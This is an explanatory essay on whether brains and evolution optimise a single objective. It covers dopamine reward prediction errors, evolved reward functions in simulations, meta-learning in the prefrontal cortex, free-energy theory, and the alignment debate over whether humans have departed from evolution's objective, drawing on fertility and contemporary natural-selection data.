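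Neuroscientists usually call the innate standard "reward", and the leading theory is that brains learn to get as much of it as they can. If so, the brain's objective would be reward, not fitness. Critics dispute the theory's account of how brains learn, and some think it is wrong to describe brains as maximising reward at all.

### Reward prediction errors

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from reward. The learner stores a value, *V*, for each situation, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. After every step it compares this estimate with what happened:

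*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next situation) − *V*(present situation)

The difference, *δ*, is the reward prediction error. Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds *αδ* to its estimate for the present situation, where *α* is the learning rate.

Suppose that a light always comes just before a drop of juice, the juice has a reward of 1, and *α* is 0.2:

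| Trial | Reward predicted after the light | Reward received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 | +0.80 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1 | +0.41 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1 | +0.13 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |

By trial 11 the light itself causes a positive error of nearly 0.9, because it comes without warning and raises the animal's estimate from almost zero.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in monkey brain cells that release dopamine. The cells fired when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the cue that predicted the juice and not at the juice itself, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice did not come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these cells signal the reward prediction error.

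A 2013 experiment by Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. Once a rat has learned that a sound predicts sugar water, it normally learns little about a light added later, because the sugar water no longer causes a prediction error. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the light too.

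Whether such learning counts as optimisation depends on the definition. The rule only corrects estimates and does not search. But an animal that uses its estimates to pick the most promising of several actions ranks its options by a quantity stored in its brain. An animal that also compares imagined plans fully meets the narrow definition. For some versions of the rule, mathematicians have proved that the learner's choices eventually maximise expected reward, provided that its surroundings stay the same and it keeps trying every action. Few animals live long enough, in stable enough surroundings, for this result to apply to them.

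### Errors or causes

In 2022 two experiments on mice produced conflicting evidence about the theory. In many versions of the theory, the error should move gradually backwards in time during training, from the reward towards the cue. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found this shift, which most earlier experiments had not. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. Under the theory, the error should not have grown as the mice gained experience, but their dopamine response to the drops grew.

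Jeong's group proposed that dopamine signals which events cause rewards. In the standard theory, an animal estimates how likely a reward is to follow a cue. In the group's theory, a reward prompts the animal to look back and estimate how reliably the cue came before it. The two estimates can differ a lot. If a bell rings 100 times and food follows 20 times, the chance of food after a bell is only 20 per cent, but the bell may have come before every meal.

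In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day with 60-second gaps between them, and the other had only six trials a day with 600-second gaps. The mice with short gaps needed an average of 94 trials before they began to lick at the tone, while those with long gaps needed 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. This contradicts the usual assumption that an animal learns more in an hour if the hour contains more examples.

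Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials, 3.6 instead of 36. Gaps of 30 and 300 seconds gave a similar ratio, with 176 and 17 trials. When the researchers used shocks and tripled the intervals, mice learned to freeze after a third as many shocks.

The number of trials makes no difference to the total learned in a fixed time if the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the interval *I* between rewards. That amount is then *kI* for some constant *k*, and a training period of length *T* contains *T*/*I* rewards, so the total learned is *kT*.

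The theory about causes predicts this rule. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, the theory assumes that the memory of an earlier event fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. The standard theory doesn't specify the learning rate, *α*, so it could fit the results if *α* were proportional to the interval, but this wouldn't explain them. The experiments are strong evidence against a fixed amount of learning per trial, and weaker evidence against learning from prediction errors in general.

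Another experiment favours the standard theory. Qian and colleagues first taught mice that a cue predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards that did not follow the cue. The mice's response to the cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue announced them. A simple backward-looking learner should treat both kinds of extra reward alike, because neither follows the original cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that mice may come to treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, so an announced reward would partly confirm the original association. Researchers could test this by measuring how far each mouse treats the two cues as equivalent before the extra rewards begin.

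Other recent work suggests that dopamine has several functions. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues reported that the dopamine signal in mice adjusted how much the animals learned from their own actions, rather than acting as the error itself. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, signals how unexpected an action is, regardless of its value. This signal strengthens whatever the animal usually does after a given sound. This kind of learning has no objective beyond repetition, though it can preserve habits that reward first established.

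The dispute is therefore more about the learning rule than about whether innate standards exist. A mouse that looks for the causes of important events still needs something to mark sugar water and shocks as important.

### How selection could shape a reward

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of such standards. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the design. Simulated animals moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each animal had an evaluation network, fixed from birth, that scored how good its state was, and an action network that chose its moves. During the animal's life, learning made a move more likely if it led to a state with a higher score. Animals that gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited slightly altered versions of the evaluation network and of the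 action network as it was before learning.

Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest before dying out. Those that only learned came a close second, and those that only evolved did much worse. This ranking is stronger evidence for the value of learning than for the value of evolved standards.

Early on, almost all the animals had similar genes for scoring closeness to food, while the genes for their first moves varied. Later, the genes for first moves became similar and the scoring genes varied. Ackley and Littman concluded that approaching food had become inborn, an example of the Baldwin effect. Once animals approach food without learning to, a faulty score for food does less harm, so selection no longer keeps the score accurate. An animal can therefore behave well even though its innate reward has drifted.

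Batali and Grundy point out that these animals had an easy task, because their health and energy were inputs to their evaluation networks. In Batali and Grundy's own simulations, nothing showed which features of the world affected fitness. In one world, each state was a row of four ones and zeros, and each action flipped one of them. States with two ones raised fitness, and those with three or four lowered it. In some simulations, the animals evolved standards that were fairly accurate but systematically distorted, and the distortions often improved their behaviour.

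The distortions make sense on a definition from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*:

best reward = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a rule that assigns a reward to each state, and *h* is the life history of an agent that learns from those rewards in a randomly chosen environment. *F*(*h*) is the agent's fitness, and E is the average over environments and lives. The definition ranks reward rules by the average fitness they lead to, so the best rule need not resemble fitness itself.

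In their first experiment, food and water were in two corners of a six-by-six grid, and the corners differed between environments. An agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The agents learned with a version of the prediction-error rule for 75,000 steps, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions.

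The best reward function gave large positive rewards for having just eaten, −0.01 when the agent was only hungry, and −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty. It therefore included a small thirst penalty of 0.04, and every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. When the penalty was much larger, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

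Selection produced the thirst penalty, which reflected the fact that agents in every environment need water in order to eat. Each agent learned for itself which corner of its environment had the water.

A second experiment produced something like play. Food was in boxes, and an agent could eat it only immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half open, so agents practised opening boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared, they could eat it at once. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

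### Why the best reward is not fitness

The largest difference appeared in a third experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues published in 2010 in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird searched three short corridors for a worm that was invisible until the bird reached it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its moves with a learned model that treated the bird's present position as the only relevant information. The bird therefore expected worms wherever it had found them before, and could not remember which corridors it had just checked.

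| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The best reward was:

*r* = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/*c*)

The number *c* is how many steps ago the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term is zero when *c* is 1 and 0.89 when *c* is 10. The bird therefore kept exploring even when its model predicted a worm where there was none.

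A bird that cared only about eating did worse than one that cared about nothing, although eating was the only measure of fitness. Its limitations were responsible, since with unlimited time, a perfect memory and an accurate model it could have worked out how to eat the most worms. Singh and colleagues cite an economic analysis by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that reaches the same conclusion for people. If we fully understood how the world works, a desire for as many descendants as possible would serve fitness better than desires for food and sex. Since we don't, selection can favour the simpler desires. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, applies the argument to engineers, who may get more of what they want from a limited program by giving it a goal different from their own.

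Temporary hints would not have helped the bird. Engineers give limited learners such hints through "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning but leave the ideal behaviour unchanged. Even the ideal plan for the bird's eating reward failed when combined with its faulty model, so the bird needed a reward that permanently changed what it tried to do.

Part of this result is true by definition, because the researchers included the fitness-based reward among the candidates, and the best candidate cannot do worse than it. The real finding is the size of the gap, which depends on the worlds and limitations they chose. They also found the rewards by testing many candidates, not by simulating evolution. In nature, the best reward can also change. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on how the others behave, so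 a reward that works well in one generation may not work in the next.

Real animals seem to have innate rewards for exploring. Rats will cross an electrified grid to reach unfamiliar places, and monkeys will work for hours at mechanical puzzles. As Singh and colleagues explain, exploring stays rewarding without food, whereas a learned reward loses its power unless food keeps following it, and babies explore soon after birth. This evidence counts against psychologists' earlier view that animals learned to like exploring because it led to food.

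### From fitness to a person's goals

A boy who wants to win a chess tournament illustrates three layers. Selection shaped his ancestors according to their fitness. As a result, his genes built a brain that treats certain events as rewards, perhaps including sweetness, warmth and approval, and that changes in particular ways when they occur. No gene refers to chess, and he acquired his wish to win during his own life.

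One gap is between fitness and innate reward. The bird simulation shows that this gap can exist from the start, even in the environment for which the reward is best, though people often describe it as a failure that appears when the world changes, as when sugar becomes cheap.

The other gap is between innate reward and acquired goals. If approval first drew the boy to chess, he may keep playing after the praise stops. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and that a learner need not have reward as its goal. For example, a person who knows that heroin would be intensely rewarding can refuse it for the sake of their family.

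Christopher Adams found a simple example of this gap in rats in 1982. He trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets elsewhere. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less afterwards. Those that had earned 500 kept pressing out of a habit that reward had created, although they no longer wanted the pellets. Later researchers had trouble producing the same effect of long training in people, so we can't assume that all human goals turn into habits this way.

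The boundary between the innate and acquired layers isn't always clear. Sweetness might be a reward in itself, or it might be an inborn prediction of the signal that sugar later sends from the gut.

### Concepts that genes cannot reach directly

Turner also argued that the gap between reward and acquired goals is hard for evolution to close. Genes can build a taste cell that responds to sugar because sugar molecules have the same shape in every generation. But children learn concepts such as debt or a grandmother's house through experience, and the brain cells that represent them differ from person to person, so genes cannot build detectors for them in the same way. A gene for fearing debt would have no fixed set of cells to connect to the fear.

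This argument would hold even without the genomic bottleneck, because a genome with unlimited space still could not specify where the brain will represent concepts that do not exist at birth.

Some findings look like exceptions. Newly hatched chicks prefer to look at shapes like a hen's head and neck, and human newborns turn towards patterns that resemble faces. These detectors are crude, and they work before the animal has learned anything. Reading also activates roughly the same small area in most people's brains, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, so learned abilities can have predictable locations. But a predictable area is not enough to identify the cells for a particular word, let alone an idea.

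Genes can still influence learned goals indirectly. A chick's inborn preference makes it watch its mother, and it then learns her individual appearance. The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that much of human motivation works similarly. In his account, simple innate circuits respond to cues such as touch or a face, and the rest of the brain learns to predict when those circuits will respond. Learned concepts can then acquire emotional force without any gene having to locate them in the brain. The mechanism proposed for the kibbutzim, which treats closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship, would fit this account. It would also show that the method fails when the cue is misleading.

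Turner's argument is therefore a good reason to expect proxies, but it does not show that acquired goals are arbitrary. Children in very different societies become attached to their parents and care what others think of them, so the indirect methods must work fairly reliably.

### A learner trained by dopamine

Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018 that the brain contains a second learning system. On their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, over many tasks. This area can then learn a new task quickly through its activity, without further changes to its connections. This two-stage process is called meta-learning.

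They tested the idea with an artificial network whose activity at each step depended on what it saw, its last action, the last reward and its own previous activity. A training program adjusted the network's connections using reward prediction errors. One task came from experiments by the psychologist Harry Harlow in the 1940s. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after six choices it got two new objects. Monkeys learned slowly at first, but after hundreds of pairs they needed only one choice to find out which object hid the food.

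The network learned to do the same. It kept solving new pairs after the researchers froze its connections, so its memory of the right object was only in its activity.

In another task, the network's choices looked like those of a planner, although its training method involved no planning. The task began with two options, each of which usually led to its own second stage but occasionally led to the other option's. When a rare transition ends in reward, a simple reward learner repeats its first choice, while a planner switches to the other option because it is more likely to lead back to the rewarded stage. The network also switched, but other researchers had already shown that some learners that do not plan can produce this pattern, so the behaviour does not prove that the network searched among options.

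Ryoma Hattori and colleagues published the best biological evidence in 2023. Mice chose between two sides, and the side more likely to give water changed from time to time. Over many days, the mice became better at adjusting their choices. In the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, the researchers blocked an enzyme that connections between neurons need in order to change. Mice then improved less over days, but those that had already mastered the task could still adjust from trial to trial. Silencing the area's activity did impair these adjustments. Slow learning seems to need changes in the area's connections, while fast learning seems to need its activity, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts.

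The experiment did not show that dopamine did the slow training, or that the prefrontal cortex compares plans. If both turn out to be true, the prefrontal cortex would be an inner optimiser within the brain, and dopamine-based learning would be the outer process that trained it. The gap between reward and acquired goals would then arise in the prefrontal cortex, which might pursue something that had only accompanied reward during that training.

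This gap should be easier to close than the one between fitness and reward, because dopamine can change a mouse's connections within days, whereas selection takes generations. But a learner that plans can avoid correction. For example, a person who has stopped drinking may stay away from bars and so never get the reward that would train them to drink again.

### Selection among patterns of activity

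Some researchers think the brain's learning is more like natural selection than like a program maximising reward. In Darwinian neurodynamics, the newer version of Edelman's theory, groups of nerve cells copy patterns of activity from one another. Hamidi and Deacon describe a 2021 computer model by Dániel Czégel and colleagues, in which many small networks each produce a sequence of activity that stands for a solution to a puzzle. Networks learn the sequences of their more successful neighbours, with errors, and better solutions spread.

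The model makes no progress for long periods and then improves suddenly, as people often do when they solve puzzles. This similarity is weak support, because a planner that searches for a long time before finding the answer would show the same pattern.

Hamidi and Deacon add that the copied patterns could represent rewards as well as solutions. A brain could then evolve new standards within one lifetime, instead of inheriting all of them. They also doubt that the brain needs to combine all its aims into one number. Evolution produced animals that can see, hear and fly by keeping whatever survived long enough to reproduce, without scoring each ability separately. But something in the brain still has to determine which patterns survive, so the question of the innate standard remains, now as a question about how those patterns are selected.

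The theory's distinctive claim is that the brain *copies* patterns. Researchers could test this by recording from two connected groups of cells while an animal solves a problem. If the theory is right, a successful pattern in one group should reappear in the other with small variations, and these variations should then spread too. Blocking the connection should stop the spread, even if each group can still learn by itself. If practice only strengthens connections within each group, there is no need to describe the learning as evolution.

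### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains minimise prediction error of a more general kind. In this theory, the errors concern everything the animal senses, not just reward. The brain can reduce them by changing its beliefs, or by acting so that the world matches its predictions. Formally, it minimises a quantity called free energy:

free energy = *D*(beliefs, best possible beliefs) − ln *p*(sensations)

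*D* measures how far the brain's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from those that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero if the two match. The other term, −ln *p*, is surprise, which is large when the animal's sensations are improbable under its model.

One objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark, quiet room until it starved. Friston and colleagues reply that animals innately expect to be fed and warm, so starving would be very surprising. Suppose an animal's inborn model gives being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry a probability of 0.1. The surprise is then 0.11 for being fed and 2.30 for being hungry. The difference of about 2.2 acts like a reward for eating.

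The reply meets the objection, but it makes the two theories hard to tell apart. One can turn any set of rewards into "expectations" by giving rewarding states a high probability, and the animal will prefer the same states as before. Exploration does not distinguish the theories either. Friston's theory predicts that animals will seek information that reduces their uncertainty, but Singh and colleagues' bird also explored because its reward led it to.

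Some evidence suggests that dopamine signals the broader kind of error. In 2017 Yuji Takahashi and colleagues gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally. The rats' dopamine cells responded when the flavour changed unexpectedly. The simplest reward theory does not predict this, because the value of the milk had not changed. The result shows that dopamine signals more than errors about reward, but it does not show that rats act to minimise errors of the broader kind.

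To separate the theories, researchers would have to estimate an animal's preferences in one set of tasks and keep those estimates fixed when predicting its behaviour in another. For example, they could take a rat that likes chocolate and vanilla milk equally and offer it two levers that give the same amount of milk. One lever always gives chocolate, and the other switches at random between the two flavours. A rat that maximises only the value of the milk should prefer neither lever. A rat that minimises surprise should prefer the predictable lever once it has learned that the other's flavours follow no pattern, unless the earlier tasks showed that it likes variety.

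## The dispute over whether people have departed from evolution's objective

Hardly anyone tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. People use contraception, stop at one or two children or have none, and few of the men who could donate sperm do so. Some alignment researchers call this a failure of alignment, because selection for spreading genes produced intelligent agents that pursue other goals. Others think that humans are a success by evolution's standard, or that evolution never had an objective for them to abandon.

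### Contraception and the speed of change

Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of the claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, where he uses it to warn about AI. In his account, selection shaped our ancestors very strictly for relative inclusive fitness, yet people do not explicitly pursue it. He thinks abilities carry over to new situations more easily than goals do, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which help correct them. Nothing similar corrects a desire that served fitness in every past situation but no longer does. People could therefore reach the Moon without ever wanting to spread their genes.

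Yudkowsky also claims that the break came when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst that was very fast compared with natural selection. He places farming earlier, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, and does not think the break came then.

An obvious reply is that most people love their children and many badly want them. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, answers that this differs from wanting to spread one's genes. He asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon, and whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that served fitness better. The example about children is stronger, because a fitness maximiser would certainly mind if its children had no genes. The scenery example is weaker because a fitness maximiser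 might also refuse to let a stranger rebuild its brain.

Tekofsky's *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* argued that some people maximise fitness, since they choose partners and careers with future children in mind. Tekofsky withdrew the claim after commenters described what a real maximiser would do. A male maximiser, for example, would donate sperm as often as possible, under a dozen false identities, from the day he learned he could. Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm seem to have fallen short of maximising fitness, because they do not appear to have spent their savings on surrogate mothers.

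Tekofsky had also described a strong new sense of belonging to a bloodline that began during a first pregnancy. A commenter pointed out that a fitness maximiser would always have cared this way about cousins and their children, in proportion to relatedness. A change that starts in pregnancy looks more like an evolved parental response. These examples are good evidence that fitness is not people's overriding goal, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect of adaptation-executers.

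### Judging success by numbers

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) accepts that brains pursue proxies but argues that only the result matters. He measures success by the number of gene copies and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. The human population grew from 2.5 billion in 1950 to about 8.3 billion in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*.

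Cannell argues that the existence of childless people doesn't show that humans have departed from evolution's objective. Many individuals in every species leave no offspring, and selection works through variation, with only some variants succeeding. He adds that if intelligence usually turned animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins left by species that died out this way, such as cities built by early relatives of elephants. We have found none. This is weak evidence, because we know of no other species that developed a technological civilisation.

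Cannell and a writer who uses the name TekhneMakre debated the point in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre mainly objected that selection promotes genes that increase their *share* of the gene pool, whatever happens to the pool's size. A gene that gives its carriers more offspring than non-carriers, but lowers everyone's number of offspring as it spreads, will therefore take over even if the population shrinks, much like defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Selection would eliminate a gene with the opposite effects, even though its spread would make the species more numerous.

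Cannell replied that groups and species compete too, which works against such genes. TekhneMakre thought that this competition contributed very little to the design of humans. TekhneMakre has the stronger argument, because selection between groups is usually weak when their members also compete with one another, as Gardner's result about groups implies. A large population is therefore a poor measure of what selection favoured in our ancestors.

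They also disagreed about whether motives matter. Cannell argued that it makes no difference to evolution whether a person dies young or decides not to have children. TekhneMakre answered that the two cases differ greatly in what the person is trying to do. By the end, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that people are misaligned with evolution's goals, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the future. TekhneMakre instead called people "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected strongly for one thing and produced agents that pursue another. Soares also grants that evolution cannot want anything.

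### Fitness as a measure of selection

In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala questioned the premise that evolution optimised people for fitness at all. One of his examples is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder has 100 moths, and a gene with a light and a dark version affects their colour. The breeder allows some of each kind to breed:

| Copies of the light version | Moths | Moths that breed |
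|---|---|---|
| Two | 36 | 36 |
| One | 48 | 36 |
| None | 16 | 8 |

Suppose that each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene. The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for light moths, and the fitnesses measure how strongly. It would be odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness.

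Sotala thinks the same is true in nature. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became common. When the air became cleaner, the light ones returned. Selection favoured one colour and then the other, so no single trait was the target throughout. In the same way, he argues, selection gave people many desires, including desires to have sex, have children, look after children and make art. The weight of each desire depends on a person's culture and circumstances. On this view, someone who chooses a small family is still following evolved desires.

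Sotala also disputes that contraception suddenly separated sex from reproduction. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, whereas farmers need children as workers and tend to have larger families. Cannell adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old. These facts weaken the claim that people have only recently been able to limit their families. But infanticide is a terrible thing for parents to do. Modern contraception is much easier, so it could still have changed how many children people have.

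The alignment researcher Leo Gao accepted most of Sotala's facts but defended "fitness is the objective" as workable shorthand. When a breeder prefers light moths, that preference determines which moths have high fitness. In a sooty city, by contrast, dark wings spread *because* they help moths survive and reproduce. Reproduction, unlike any particular colour, therefore explains why selection favours dark wings in one century and light wings in another.

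Gao also pointed out that old desires can have new results. Curiosity and the fear of death do not prescribe particular actions, so people have to work out how to act on them, and this eventually led them to eradicate smallpox. Sotala agreed that a desire can persist after it stops serving the function it evolved for. He rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognisable, since we can still understand what motivates Homer's characters.

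Gao's shorthand works well for explaining why moths or people have a trait. It works less well as a description of a target that people were supposed to adopt, but Gao did not need such a target. The argument that desires no longer reliably produce their old effects requires only that those effects once helped the desires to spread.

### One woman, several answers

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A hypothetical woman could raise three children but uses contraception and has one. She uses the time and money she saves to help her sister, who has one more child as a result. The woman also carries a gene variant that slightly increases the chance of a long education and a late first birth.

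| What we count | Result | Has she fallen short? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own children | One instead of three | Yes |
| Her inclusive fitness | A change of −2 + ½ × 1 = −1.5 | Yes |
| Her grandchildren, if her only child has four and three children would have had one each | Four instead of three | No |
| The share of her gene version, if its carriers have fewer children on average | Falls | Yes |
| The share of a gene that everyone carries | Stays at 100 per cent | No |
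| The number of people since 1950 | Has more than tripled | No |

The result for grandchildren depends on invented numbers, but it shows why the period over which descendants are counted matters. Parents who have fewer children now could have more descendants later if they can give each child a better start.

We also learn little about a woman's fitness, in the usual sense of expected offspring, from how many children she has. We would need the average for many women with the same traits. Symons (1990) adds in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that differences in number of offspring count as natural selection only if they result from differences in the individuals' design.

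The comparison we choose matters as much as the unit. For most of history the human population grew very slowly, so the average woman had only slightly more than two children who lived to become parents. Compared with her ancestors, a mother of two today does about as well. But she falls far short of what she could do, because many people today could raise six or eight children. TekhneMakre compares people with what they could do, while Cannell compares humans with other apes.

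### Fertility figures

World fertility has fallen from almost five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). Our World in Data (2024) defines this rate as the number of children a woman would have if one year's birth rates applied throughout her fertile life. It can therefore dip when women postpone births, even if they later have as many children as before.

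A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay the same size in the long run. According to the Pew Research Center, Africa is the only region above this level, with 4.0 children per woman, compared with 1.9 in Asia and 1.8 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

*Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that in August 2026 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that world fertility had probably fallen below replacement for the first time. They relied partly on a higher replacement threshold of about 2.20, because more children die in poor countries. bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN also projects a fertility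 rate of 1.8 in 2100. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) notes that where fertility has fallen to 1.5 or less, it has tended to remain low.

On these figures, Cannell's argument would hold only for a limited time. Population growth has been enormous so far, but it would be odd to call people aligned with reproduction in 2050 and misaligned in 2060 because the total had started to fall. Cannell counts only what has already happened and regards predictions of failure as circular.

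We can learn much less about natural selection from the figures. If every woman had half as many children, the population would shrink but each gene's share would stay the same. To find out whether selection is acting, we need to know whether people who have more children differ genetically from those who have fewer.

### Selection in living populations

In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009) used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. They compared women's traits with their numbers of children, estimated how heritable the traits were, and predicted how the average would change, following the same logic as Lande's equation for the wolves. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *We're not there yet*, the sample was 2,238 women from two generations who had passed menopause,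 and the researchers largely removed the effects of education, smoking and contraception.

They predicted that after ten generations the women of Framingham would be 2 centimetres shorter and 1 kilogram heavier, would have their first child five months earlier, and would reach menopause ten months later. Culture could overwhelm changes this small. Douglas Ewbank, who did the statistical analysis, told Time in *Darwin Lives! Modern Humans Are Still Evolving* that a new school-lunch programme could cancel them out, although the women would still differ from what they would have been without selection.

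Selection may act faster where customs stay the same. The review *The Biodemography of Fertility* reports that women's age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years in a Canadian island population that did not limit births. Milot and colleagues (2011) found that the genetic part of this change was larger than expected from chance alone.

In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) gave Icelanders a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many DNA variants on years of education. The score explains only 3.7 per cent of the differences in education among Icelanders. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Women with higher scores also had their first child later,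 by about seven months per standard deviation.

From these numbers, Kong and colleagues calculated how fast the average score should fall. The women had 2.84 children on average, and each child gets half its genes from its mother, so women's contribution is:

(−0.084/2)/2.84 = −0.015 standard deviations per generation

The women's average age at childbirth was 27.5, which makes this −0.0054 per decade. Men contribute another −0.0033. After the researchers allowed for people with high scores having their children later, the total came to −0.0104 per decade. The scores of Icelanders born from 1940 onwards had actually fallen by 0.0122 per decade, which agrees with that total within the margin of error. At about 0.01 per decade, the average would take 1,000 years to fall by one standard deviation, though the full genetic influence on education may be declining two to three times faster than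 the score.

Most of this selection works through early births. If we leave out the children born to mothers aged 21 or younger (18 per cent of all the children), women's scores no longer predict how many children they have. Women with higher scores have fewer children in their twenties but make up for it after 30. The link between scores and number of children is a little weaker among women with the same amount of education, but it remains, so time spent in school doesn't fully explain it.

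Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found the same pattern in a larger sample. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, they tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people of European ancestry. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predicted fewer children in both generations they studied. The effect was concentrated among poorer people and younger parents, and reversed among older parents. Their explanation is that people who can earn more have more money for children, but also give up more income when they stop work to raise them.

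In Estonia, selection for early first births was stronger among women with less schooling. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) reports that each standard deviation of delay in first birth was associated with a loss of about 30 per cent of the average number of children for women with only primary education, and 14 per cent for women with higher education. These figures show the selection pressure, but they don't show how far the population will respond to it, because they describe the women's behaviour and not their genes.

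The direction of selection can change over time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) found that genetic variants that now predict more schooling became more common over the long run, whereas in Iceland they have recently become less common. Nobody went to school for most of that period, so selection must have acted on something else that these variants influence. The result fits Sotala's description of moths that selection pushes first one way and then the other.

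These studies leave little doubt that selection still acts on people, and in several recent populations it has favoured earlier births. They also support Yudkowsky's point about speed. World fertility more than halved in about three generations, while selection would take ten generations to make first births in the Framingham population five months earlier. deCODE genetics, the company behind the Icelandic study, points out that education levels in Iceland rose for decades even as the genetic score fell.

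Selection might eventually raise fertility again. A commenter on Cannell's essay argued that groups with many children will replace those with few. *Natural selection and quantitative genetics of life-history traits in western women*, a study of twins, found substantial heritable variation in fitness, which Fisher's theorem requires for selection to increase it. It also found that women with a university education had 35 per cent lower fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling, but education explained only 2 per cent of the variation in fitness between women. Fisher's theorem does not predict whether births will rise, because a changing culture can lower them faster than selection raises them. Children can also leave the groups they grew up in and have smaller families than their parents did.

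### Evidence that could settle the factual questions

Comparisons between siblings would show more clearly how much of this selection is genetic. Sisters share a family background but inherit different variants, so if the sister with the higher education score has fewer children, that background cannot explain the difference. Researchers could also use Iceland's genealogy, which is almost complete for people born after 1910, to count the great-grandchildren of small and large families. If small families had more great-grandchildren, limiting births would look much less like a departure from fitness.

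To test what people want, one could separate having genetic descendants from raising them. Sperm donation comes close to this because other people raise the children, and most men show little interest in it. A survey could ask people who want a child how much they would give up to have additional genetic children they would never meet. Sotala's view needs a different test. If people evolved to have smaller families when each child takes more resources to raise, the same change in those resources should affect family size similarly among foragers, farmers and city dwellers.

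None of these results would settle whether to count genes, people or populations, or whether to compare a childless couple with their ancestors or with what they could have done. Even if Cannell and Yudkowsky agreed on every birth and gene frequency, Cannell could still call 8 billion people a success, and Yudkowsky could still call the couple's choice a departure from what selection favoured.

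## The dispute over whether the picture fits trained AI systems

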